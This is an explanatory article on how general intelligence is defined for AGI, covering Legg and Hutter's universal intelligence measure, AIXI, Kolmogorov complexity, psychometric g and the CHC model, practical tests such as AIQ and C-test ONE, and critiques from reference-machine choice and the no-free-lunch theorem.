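# Formal and Psychometric Definitions of General Intelligence Applied to AGI

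## The algorithmic and psychometric traditions of defining intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is machine intelligence that extends across many kinds of task, unlike that of a chess engine or a spam filter. Beyond that rough idea, researchers and companies disagree about what the term requires. Some definitions are economic. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Other definitions start from a theory of intelligence and derive what a general machine would have to do. These theories come mostly from the mathematics of computation and the statistical study of human test scores.

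The choice of definition matters because the same system can be AGI under one definition and not under another. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that he had named no definition, test or threshold.

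Two weeks later, Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) collected incompatible answers from people who have worked on the subject for years. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates AGI to the first large language models because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He separates generality from level of ability, so he considers the early models general even though they were barely articulate, and a pocket calculator narrow even though it is superhuman. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness denies that even today's systems qualify, because a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet first. The two men hardly disagree about what the machines can do, but Agüera y Arcas judges them by the range of tasks they can perform and Bach by how little they need in order to learn.

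Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, made the comparison more formally, using the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The systems qualified as AGI under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on a psychological profile of abilities or under François Chollet's, which is based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Under economic definitions, the claim could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise illustrates how the definitions disagree but settles nothing about newer systems. Still, Aguilera Briones seems right to conclude that performance levels, ability profiles and learning efficiency are three different quantities rather than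 three estimates of one.

In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) observes that engineers build so much task knowledge into a specialised system that testing it partly tests them. He credits Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov to the IBM research team, helped by a powerful computer. A general system needs a test of ability rather than of performance on particular tasks, and designing one requires a theory of intelligence. He names two ways to develop such a test. One is to adapt the tests that psychologists use on humans and animals, and the other is to derive tests from algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of how long a description an object needs.

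### The algorithmic tradition

Formal definitions of intelligence usually start from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) builds its measure on this framework. An agent chooses actions in an environment, which can be anything the agent can act in, such as a game, a test or a job. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good its current situation is. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, but this goal can represent many different tasks because whoever designs the environment decides what earns reward. People train dogs the same way, rewarding a trick with a treat because they can't explain to the dog what they want.

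Legg and Hutter give the example of a game with two 50-cent coins. Each round, the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so an agent that always guesses 1 earns 50 cents a round on average and an agent that always guesses 2 earns 25. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in only 32%. An agent that keeps count of the results will switch its guess to 2 and then earn 64 cents a round on average, while an agent that always guesses 1 will earn 32.

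Almost any test can be described this way, so an algorithmic definition of intelligence can cover every environment that a computer could run. There are infinitely many of these environments, so they cannot all count equally towards a total score. Algorithmic definitions therefore give simpler environments more weight, which requires a measure of simplicity.

The measure treats programs as descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. For a string of bits x,

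K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x },

where p is a program, l(p) is its length, and U is the reference machine, the universal computer on which one counts program lengths. Take a string of a trillion zeros. Printed out, it would fill about a million long books, yet a program needs only a loop and a count, and the count takes about 40 bits. A record of a trillion coin tosses is another matter. Almost certainly no program much shorter than the record itself will print it, and the reason is plain counting. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter than n, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have such a program.

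No general procedure computes K, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell whether those will ever stop and print the string. Compression software gives an upper limit. If a file shrinks to a million bits, its complexity is at most a million bits plus the length of the decompressor, though a shorter program might exist.

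K also depends on the reference machine, since a loop that takes a few characters in one programming language may take a few dozen in another. The invariance theorem limits the damage. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, traces it to work by Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin in the 1960s. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses the languages LISP and Python to illustrate it. Suppose a string has a short program in Python and one wants a short program in LISP. Write a Python interpreter in LISP and put it in front of the Python program. The combination prints the string, and the extra length is the length of the interpreter, which is the same whatever the string. The argument works in the other direction too, so

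|K_LISP(x) − K_Python(x)| < c

for a single constant c and every string x.

How useful this result is depends on the size of c. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov as supposing that reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A few hundred bits hardly matter for the text of *War and Peace*, his example, but they are several times the length of a fifty-bit string. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) warns that the theorem itself puts no upper limit on c.

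A measure of complexity makes it possible to apply Occam's razor (prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence) mathematically. Legg and Hutter use the example of an ordinary intelligence test question in which the test-taker must continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. Both answers fit the data, but people choose 10 because "add two" is the shorter rule.

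Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, applies the same preference to environments by giving each environment μ the prior weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes how the environment behaves. These weights are set before any testing and determine how much each environment counts towards the total. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description gets 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description gets about a millionth. Legg and Hutter use a reference machine on which no valid program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights at or below one even though there are infinitely many environments. The halving also magnifies the constant in the invariance theorem, so if two reference machines differ by 100 bits on some environment, its weight changes by a factor of about 10^30.

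A complex environment is not necessarily a difficult one. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment with many intricate rules that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its description is long, so its weight is tiny, but an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score in it.

### The psychometric tradition

Psychologists' approach to intelligence grew out of testing schoolchildren. Alfred Binet's 1905 test, the first modern intelligence test, set children 30 short tasks, such as naming parts of the body, comparing weights and remembering digits, and compared each child with others of the same age. The test gained its standing because its scores predicted how children would do at school, although it was not based on a theory of all possible problems.

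Researchers who compared many people's scores on many mental tests found that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Charles Spearman attributed this to a general ability that contributes to performance on all the tests, which he called g. Legg and Hutter describe g as the correlation itself, but more precisely it is the statistical factor that accounts for the correlations, and it is estimated using factor analysis.

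An example with three tests and invented numbers shows how the method works. Suppose that, across a large group of people, scores in vocabulary and shape puzzles correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and arithmetic at 0.48, and puzzles and arithmetic at 0.42. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 that they have no such link.) The analyst looks for one hidden quantity, or factor, that varies between people and would produce all three correlations. Each test's correlation with the factor is called its "loading". If nothing else links the tests, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for arithmetic fit: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in a test's scores that is associated with the factor,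 here 64% for vocabulary and 36% for arithmetic.

Three tests provide little evidence for a single general factor, because an analyst can usually choose three loadings that match the three correlations. Ten tests provide a stricter check, since ten loadings must match 45 correlations. One factor tends to account for much of the pattern but not all of it. Verbal tests, for instance, correlate with one another more strongly than g alone predicts, so the analyst adds further factors to account for the remainder. Even a good fit does not establish what g is. The same correlations could come from a single mental capacity or from many small abilities that different tests draw on in overlapping sets.

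Raymond Cattell proposed the best-known division below g, between fluid ability, which is reasoning on unfamiliar problems, and crystallized ability, which is knowledge and skill already acquired. A teenager may match an adult on fluid ability, as Legg and Hutter note, but still trail on crystallized ability because they have had fewer years to learn. Vocabulary tests mainly measure crystallized ability, while Raven's progressive matrices, in which the test-taker picks the shape that best continues a pattern, mainly measure fluid ability.

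The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model joins this distinction, as Cattell's student John Horn extended it, to a hierarchy that John Carroll published in 1993 after reanalysing more than 460 sets of test data. It has three levels:

| Level | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General | One factor that runs through all mental tests | g |
| Broad | Roughly ten or more wide abilities, depending on the version | Fluid reasoning |
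| Narrow | Dozens of specific abilities, each under a broad one | Induction: finding the rule behind a set of examples |

Each level of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model summarises correlations in the level below. Narrow abilities that correlate form a broad ability, and correlations among the broad abilities form the general factor, g, at the top. The model bears Horn's name, but he never accepted a general factor, which was a long-standing point of disagreement. The AGI Score, which Hendrycks et al. proposed in 2025, draws its ten domains largely from the broad level.

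### All possible problems, or differences among people

The two traditions overlap more than their origins suggest. In a Raven puzzle, the right answer is the one the simplest pattern predicts, so the test also relies on Occam's razor. But the psychometric tradition starts from differences among people, while the algorithmic tradition starts from all possible problems and derives a score for any agent, even if no human ever takes the test.

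Psychometric measures of intelligence are based on differences between people, which causes problems when they are applied to machines. Factor analysis cannot detect an ability that everyone has in equal measure, however important it is, because the ability creates no differences and therefore no correlations. For example, nearly every adult can carry a cup of coffee across a crowded room, and no IQ test includes this task. People do differ in how well they remember a row of digits, but Legg and Hutter point out that such memory tasks are trivial for a computer. Modern IQ scores also follow a bell curve with a mean of 100, so a score is a position within a group. Legg and Hutter prefer an absolute scale for machines because they think relative scoring would break down when performance can differ by many orders of magnitude and changes as the technology advances.

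Algorithmic definitions of intelligence have less empirical support than psychometric ones. Psychologists have long had evidence that IQ scores predict academic performance, whereas the case for weighting all computable environments by simplicity rests on theoretical argument.

Three questions apply to any definition of AGI that draws on either tradition: what it counts as intelligence, whether anyone can measure that, and whether independent judges would agree when a system has met it. A definition can do well on one and badly on another. In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring proposed that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure, which makes measurement and agreement easy but leaves unclear what the tests are measuring. A score based on Kolmogorov complexity defines exactly what it counts once someone has fixed the reference machine, but nobody can compute it.

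## Universal intelligence as success across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and summarized what many of them share: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula for universal intelligence, published in 2007, expresses this sentence mathematically, more or less phrase by phrase.

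### Deriving the formula

An agent, written π, is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. Legg and Hutter put no limit on how the agent arrives at those probabilities, so π could be a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment, μ, is a rule that takes the same history and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. Each environment's rewards define the agent's goal, so the goal has no separate symbol.

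An agent's ability to achieve a goal is then the amount of reward it can expect, but that amount depends on how long one is prepared to wait. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 every cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent has about 90 points and the second has 36. At cycle 640 they are level, and from then on the second agent is ahead.

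Reinforcement learning researchers usually settle such comparisons by discounting, which multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks with delay. If the factor is 0.95 per cycle, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 when it is ten cycles away and about 0.004 when it is a hundred cycles away. In effect, the agent looks about 20 cycles ahead. But any fixed horizon is too short for some task (five moves are enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess), and Legg and Hutter did not want a definition of intelligence with an adjustable setting in it. They removed the discount factor and instead admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of agent π in environment μ is

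V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1,

where r₁ is the reward in the first cycle, and so on, and E is the average over all the ways the interaction could go.

With this cap, each environment determines how much speed matters. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent can go up or down, and in cycle k it earns 2^(−k) if its latest action differs from the one before. The rewards available after the tenth cycle total less than a thousandth of a point, so an agent that is slow to learn to alternate gains almost nothing from it. Some people objected that rewards in the real world need not be capped. Legg and Hutter replied that the world itself does not give rewards. They said a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent, and the cap would apply to that system.

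Legg and Hutter took the "wide range of environments" to be every environment that a computer could simulate. A larger set would include environments with no finite description, which nobody could run as a test. The computable set still includes environments that involve chance, because a short program can specify that heads and tails are equally likely, even though no program can predict a particular series of coin tosses. Legg and Hutter also point out that no known law of physics is incomputable in this sense.

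What remains is to combine infinitely many values into one score. Legg and Hutter multiply each value by the environment's prior weight, 2^(−K(μ)), and add up the results. The universal intelligence of an agent, written with the Greek capital upsilon, is the weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ with capped rewards.

Legg and Hutter chose these weights because they want the score to favour agents that act on the simplest explanation of what they have seen, even though this sometimes fails. They imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player who says yes wins the note, but in the thirteenth round the man will shoot anyone who says yes. An intelligent player will soon say yes every time and will therefore die in that round, while a player who doesn't see the pattern might survive. One such game should not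 count against the intelligent player, and it hardly affects the score, because the version with the gunshot takes longer to describe than the version without it and so gets less weight.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a reason for weighting them this way. Someone could accept V as the formula's measure of success in each environment and still prefer other weights.

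### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments, with shortest descriptions of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist gets the maximum reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing in the others, while a generalist does moderately well in the two simpler environments and poorly in the third.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's value | Specialist's contribution | Generalist's value | Generalist's contribution |
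|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.0750 |
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0156 |
| 10 bits | 0.00098 | 1 | 0.00098 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Total | | | 0.001 | | 0.091 |

The generalist scores about 93 times as much as the specialist, even though the specialist performs perfectly in the most complex environment, where the generalist scores only 0.1. More than four-fifths of the generalist's total comes from the 3-bit environment. Raising its score in the 10-bit environment from 0.1 to 1 would add less than 0.001 to its total, the same gain as raising its score in the 3-bit environment from 0.6 to about 0.607.

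Legg and Hutter's ranking of agents follows the same logic. An agent that acts at random ranks lowest among agents that are not trying to fail. Its score is low but not zero, since some environments give reward whatever the agent does. Deep Blue's value in chess is very high, but the rules of chess take many more than ten bits to describe, and it can do nothing in other environments. Legg and Hutter therefore place it below a very basic learner, which keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. This learner picks the action that looks best 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.

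More capable learners rank higher. The basic learner can't learn to alternate between up and down because its table doesn't include its own previous action, whereas an agent that records its last two actions can. In another example, a playground slide, resting at the bottom for the first two cycles earns 1/32 and then 1/64, while climbing earns nothing and then 1/4 on the way down. An agent that looks two steps ahead will climb, while one that looks only at the next reward will rest. Legg and Hutter base this ranking on what each agent can exploit, without calculating any scores, and they concede that the method rarely works for more complicated agents. They don't know where humans would rank. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain specialises in processing sensory information, and Legg and Hutter allow that some learning algorithms might score nearly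 as well.

### AIXI, the highest possible score

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined before he and Legg devised the measure, has the highest possible score. In every cycle, AIXI weights each computable environment it might be in by that environment's prior probability and by how well it predicted the history so far. It then considers the possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

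Suppose that only the 3-bit and 5-bit environments are consistent with AIXI's observations, and that both predicted those observations equally well. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, a ratio of four to one, so AIXI assigns them probabilities of 80% and 20%. One action would yield a reward of 0.5 in the 3-bit environment and 0 in the 5-bit environment, for an expected reward of 0.40. Another would yield 0.3 and 0.9, for an expected reward of 0.42. AIXI chooses the second action, even though it is the worse choice in the more probable environment.

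No agent can have a higher Υ than AIXI, because AIXI maximises the sum that defines Υ. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI's equations, so AIXI's place at the top is not independent evidence that the measure is right. The measure gets stronger support from Hutter's proof that AIXI's performance converges to the best possible in any environment where a general agent can achieve this. But AIXI needs the value of K for every environment, which no program can compute, so AIXI can serve only as an upper limit.

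### Complexity of the environment, not difficulty

Legg and Hutter weight environments by the length of their rules rather than by their difficulty, although psychologists often describe intelligence as the ability to handle complexity. They call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex, so an environment with intricate rules can still be easy. They weight by rule length because Occam's razor is a principle for choosing between explanations. An agent trying to work out which environment it is in compares possible descriptions of its surroundings, and the razor favours the shortest, even if the best way to behave there is complex.

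Hernández-Orallo (2026) takes the opposite view in *Artificiality's First Exam*, arguing that simple, uninteresting environments dominate Legg and Hutter's measure, and that a test should instead grade each environment by the shortest description of an acceptable way to behave in it. The worked example supports his first point, since the 3-bit environment determines almost all of the score. Whether this is a fault depends on the test's purpose. A score that gives most weight to the simplest patterns shows whether an agent can learn, but it is poor at comparing two agents that have both mastered those patterns.

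### What the formula leaves out

Υ depends only on an agent's actions and the rewards that follow, not on how much computation produces the actions. Legg and Hutter reject definitions of intelligence that include efficient use of resources. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human for having a smaller brain. Efficiency with data does count, because an agent that learns an environment in fewer cycles collects more of the available reward.

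An agent's score also doesn't depend on how it produces its behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes for intelligent in conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table, and he took this to show that good behaviour is not enough for intelligence. Legg and Hutter accept that such a table could score highly on their measure, but they don't see this as a problem. In their view, a machine that succeeds in a huge range of environments is intelligent however it works inside. Likewise, understanding and consciousness count towards their measure only if they improve performance in some environment.

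The formula also has no separate term for harm. Suppose an environment rewards an agent for delivering parcels, but its designer forgot to deduct anything for running over cats. Two agents that deliver the same number of parcels then get equal scores there, even if only one of them runs over cats. The full sum also includes environments that do deduct reward for this, so an agent with a very high score must be able to avoid cats when doing so increases its reward, but the score doesn't indicate what it will do otherwise.

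### Attempts to build a test

Legg and Hutter presented Υ as a definition and left constructing a test to later work. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed a test meant to work for any examinee, including animals and machines not yet built, whatever its speed or ability. They call it an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs.

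A short test cannot rely on an average over infinitely many environments, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe set conditions on the ones it uses. The environments must tell agents apart, respond immediately and be balanced, so that an agent acting at random can expect a score of zero. This excludes environments that reward every agent. Complex environments also count for more than in Legg and Hutter's definition. The test adjusts to the examinee's level as it runs, so the designers need not choose in advance between environments too simple for a strong agent and environments too complex for a weak one. The test has four versions, depending on whether it takes time into account and whether the examiner can stop it early.

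Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, stayed closer to the original formula. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), avoids computing K by generating environments from random programs. A computer picks each bit of a program as if by tossing a coin, until the program is complete. A particular 3-bit program therefore comes up once in 8 draws on average and a particular 10-bit program once in 1,024, so simple environments appear more often, in the proportions the weights require. The examiner runs the agent in each sampled environment and averages the results without further weighting. In AIQ, every program that produces an environment adds to that environment's weight, whereas in Υ only the shortest one counts.

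For their reference machine, Legg and Veness adapted BF, a toy programming language with eight symbols, by adding a ninth that produces random values. Before each cycle, the agent's recent actions go onto the program's input tape. The program then runs for at most 1,000 steps. The first symbol of its output becomes the reward, scaled to between −100 and +100, and the second becomes the observation. Legg and Veness discarded programs that ran too long, ignored their input or produced no output. They also ran each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, which gives a randomly acting agent an AIQ of zero.

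They tested six kinds of agent. One acted at random, and another, Freq, tracked the average reward for each action and ignored its observations. Three were versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation: Q(0), the more general Q(λ), and HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate. The last, MC-AIXI, is a workable approximation of AIXI that learns a model of its environment and simulates possible futures. In runs of 100,000 cycles, scores rose in the order listed here, with MC-AIXI highest. In shorter runs the other agents kept their order but MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its complex model takes longer to learn. More simulations per move consistently raised MC-AIXI's score. Learning from a longer history stopped helping at a depth of about eight, though the error margins make this uncertain.

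These results modestly support the measure. The AIQ ranked the agents in the order their designers expected, and the order held when Legg and Veness changed the tape size or swapped the positions of reward and observation. But they used only one reference machine, and the choice of machine can change the ranking of limited agents. Legg and Veness also say that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct. The sampled environments were small. Nearly 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, and those with fewer than five were not very interesting, although the researchers often failed to understand programs of 30 symbols.

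### Language models

Large language models could in principle take a test like the AIQ, with actions, observations and rewards written as text. The closest recent work uses the C-test, an older relative of universal intelligence that Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998. Test-takers continue letter sequences, each graded by its Kt complexity, a variant of Kolmogorov complexity proposed by the mathematician Leonid Levin. Kt adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, which makes it computable. Legg and Hutter suggested using Kt instead of Kolmogorov complexity in any practical version of their own measure.

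In October 2026 Hernández-Orallo published a new version, C-test ONE, in which a small language model replaces the reference machine. The "programs" are hints in ordinary language, such as "Month names reversed" for one sequence. A hint counts as fewer bits the more predictable it is to the small model after reading the start of the sequence. If the model assigns the hint a probability of 1/1,024, the hint counts as 10 bits, and if the model then needs 4,096 tokens (word fragments) to produce the right continuation, that adds 12 bits. The difficulty of the sequence is the lowest total found in the search for hints, here 22 bits. The test excludes sequences that have a rival explanation with a similar total. For example, it excludes "a, b, b, c, c" because the next letter is c if the nth letter appears n times, but d if every letter after a appears twice.

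Hernández-Orallo generated 151 sequences, of which 51 passed all the filters when the reference machine was Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. He gave them to twelve language models, which had to supply the next five terms without an error. Difficulty in bits predicted failure well, with a correlation of −0.79 with success. According to the fitted curves, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds more than two-thirds of the time up to 129 bits and less than one-third beyond 190, while the small Qwen2.5-1.5B is already below one-third at 11 bits. The hardest sequence was 380 bits, so a weak model can set and check problems that much stronger models usually fail.

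The test covers only part of what Υ measures. Examinees predict sequences but never act, so they need not explore, a limitation Legg and Veness had criticised in the original C-test. The sequences are in English and draw heavily on Western culture, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that favours no culture or species. Simple items cannot dominate the result, however, because the score is the difficulty at which a model's success rate falls to one half. Three of the 51 sequences had a simpler reading than the intended one, and removing the faulty items strengthened the correlation to −0.84.

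Hernández-Orallo also describes a rival test, SuperARC (2026), in which language models asked for the pattern behind a sequence mostly gave the equivalent of "print the sequence". He attributes this to the choice of items, mostly strings of zeros and ones, in which a model's knowledge of the world plays no role. The two tests thus reflect different views on whether they should measure cultural knowledge.

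### No threshold for AGI

Υ is a continuous scale from agents that fail in every environment up to AIXI, with no threshold for general intelligence. Legg and Hutter intended this, and they end with a quotation from a researcher who wanted to judge one program more intelligent than another "rather than identify some absolute criterion". Legg and Veness consider the continuous scale an advantage over the pass-or-fail Turing test because it can register small improvements.

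Calling a system AGI on this basis requires choosing a cut-off. In *The IQ of Artificial Intelligence*, Dobrev (2018) explicitly uses one for a related test, counting programs that score above a minimum as AI. He thinks it better to fix the minimum after the test is over, which may be reasonable for picking winners but means that nobody can know beforehand what would qualify. A cut-off on Υ would also not guarantee breadth. In the example with three environments, an agent that scored 0.73 in the 3-bit environment and zero in the other two would match the generalist's total.

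A cut-off at human performance would be hard to set because nobody knows a human's Υ. In the nearest experiment, researchers on anYnt, the project that produced the anytime test, compared people with a simple form of Q-learning, a method that dates from 1989, in small environments of three, six or nine states. Legg and Veness report that the people did no better than the algorithm, so the algorithm would have met a human-level cut-off on that test. They suspect that the environments, whose structure was largely random, suited algorithms better than people.

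## Whether intelligence can be measured without favouring some tasks

Universal intelligence gives extra weight to simple environments, which critics have attacked in two ways. Some point out that the description lengths used to measure simplicity depend on the choice of reference machine. Others appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that if all problems count equally, no agent is better than any other.

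### The choice of reference machine

A different reference machine gives the environments different weights, and a change of a few bits can be enough to alter which agent scores higher. Preferring one ranking over another therefore requires a reason to prefer one machine.

The three environments in the earlier example had descriptions of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Someone who wanted the specialist to win could build a new reference machine that begins by reading one bit. If the bit is 0, the machine runs the 10-bit environment. If it is 1, the machine runs the rest of the program as the old reference machine would. The 10-bit environment now has a 1-bit description, and every other description is one bit longer.

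| Environment | New length | New weight | Specialist's contribution | Generalist's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formerly 3 bits | 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0375 |
| Formerly 5 bits | 6 bits | 0.0156 | 0 | 0.0078 |
| Formerly 10 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.5 | 0.095 |

The generalist scored about 93 times as much as the specialist on the old machine, but the specialist scores about five times as much as the generalist on the new one, even though the agents are the same. The new machine is still universal, and no description length has changed by more than nine bits, well below the hundreds of bits by which Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to differ.

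Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how far this kind of manipulation can go. They tested a slightly different version of Hutter's own measure, which discounts future rewards and gives scores between 0 and 1. The proofs rely on how weak the requirements for a universal weighting are. It must give every environment some positive weight, but it can give 99.9% of the total to just one.

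Their main construction, the "dogmatic prior", starts from any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions), however foolish. They define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward forever after the first deviation. Suppose AIXI initially gives this environment a probability of about 99% and all the normal environments together about 1%. Deviating then has an expected reward of at most about 0.01, because only the normal environments would give any reward. AIXI will therefore follow the policy as long as the expected reward for doing so is higher than that of deviating. It can't discover its mistake, because the punishing environment looks exactly like the normal ones while it obeys, so the odds stay at 99 to 1.

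With such a prior, AIXI might predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, although tossing a coin would get half of them right. An AIXI that maximizes only the next reward avoids this problem, because the threatened punishment comes later. A poor choice of reference machine also generally does less harm in pure prediction than in action. A predictor sees the correct answer whatever it guessed, so the poor choice causes only a limited number of extra errors, whereas an agent never sees what its untried actions would have earned.

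Leike and Hutter derive several results about scores:

- For any computable policy, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close as one likes to the maximum. "Do nothing" is such a policy.
- An AIXI built on one machine can score as close as one likes to the minimum when a different machine sets the weights.
- For any AIXI, there is a weighting under which it scores almost 0 and some other agent scores almost 1. The trick is to find AIXI's first action and give nearly all the weight to an environment that punishes this action forever and rewards any other.
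- On a single fixed machine, computable policies come as close as one likes to every score that any policy can achieve, including AIXI's. A program could store AIXI's first thousand actions, say, in a table, and with enough entries discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible.

These results don't imply that all agents score the same on a fixed machine, and AIXI still has the highest score on the machine it was built with. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) also cites Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no agent can get more reward than AIXI in one environment without getting less in another. But Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property. Suppose agent B did at least as well as agent A everywhere and better somewhere. The two would have to act differently after some shared history. Some computable environment reproduces this history,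 then rewards A's choice forever and gives B nothing, so B does worse there, which contradicts the assumption.

Hutter proved that AIXI's performance converges to the best possible, but only for classes of environments in which a single agent can eventually do as well as possible in every environment. The class of all computable environments is not one of these, so the proof doesn't solve the problem.

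One could exclude contrived machines, and Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural, but a criterion for naturalness is hard to find. They describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, which amounts to moving at random from machine to machine, where a move is more likely if a shorter program makes one machine simulate the other. The natural machines would be those visited most often in the long run, but Müller found that no stable long-run distribution exists.

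Another idea is to accept only machines that a short program can translate to and from some trusted machine. But choosing the trusted machine raises the same problem, and the restriction may not exclude many machines. Leike and Hutter calculate that a dogmatic machine with a threshold of 0.001 needs at most ten extra bits to run the original machine's programs. The translator for the other direction must include a description of the policy, but a policy such as "do nothing" has a very short description.

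Researchers could publish a simple reference machine, such as the adapted BF language in Legg and Veness's test, before testing any agents. This would prevent anyone from rigging the ranking in favour of a particular agent, but it would not make the ranking correct, since another team could choose a different machine just as honestly and get a different order.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert proved a no-free-lunch theorem for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one for search and optimisation in 1997. To illustrate the learning theorem, suppose a learner sees the first two bits of a three-bit string and must predict the third. The eight possible strings form four pairs, and the strings in each pair share their first two bits.

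| First two bits | Possible strings | "Repeat the last bit" is right on | "Switch the last bit" is right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000, 001 | 000 | 001 |
| 01 | 010, 011 | 011 | 010 |
| 10 | 100, 101 | 100 | 101 |
| 11 | 110, 111 | 111 | 110 |

In each pair, one string ends in 0 and the other in 1, so any prediction is right for exactly one of them. Every learner therefore gets four of the eight strings right. Guessing at random doesn't help, because a learner that predicts 1 with probability 70% is right 70% of the time on one string and 30% on the other, which still averages 50%. The general theorem rests on the same kind of cancellation, since for every problem where a learner's guess about unseen cases is right, there is another that looks identical so far where the guess is wrong.

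This is an objection to universal measures only if a measure of general intelligence should cover all possible problems and count them equally. A measure that did both would give every agent the same score, which would make it useless. Legg and Hutter accept broad coverage, at least of computable environments, but reject equal weights.

Unequal weights do break the tie. Suppose 000 and 111 get a quarter of the total weight each, because they follow the simplest rule, and the other six strings get a twelfth each. "Repeat" now scores 2/3 and "switch" scores 1/3. But if 010 and 101 get the large weights instead, the scores swap. The learner whose assumptions match the weights does better, so ranking the learners this way requires a good justification for the weights.

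Infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight, because the weights would add up to infinity. The weights must therefore shrink towards zero. Since only finitely many environments have descriptions below any given length, nearly all the complex ones must have tiny weights. This gives Legg and Hutter's approach some support, but it doesn't determine the weights of the few environments that dominate the score.

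In *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009), Bill Hibbard showed that Legg and Hutter's measure needs a constraint on the reference machine to be unbiased. He also adapted the measure to finite state machines, which have a limited number of internal states, and proved a no-free-lunch result for that version.

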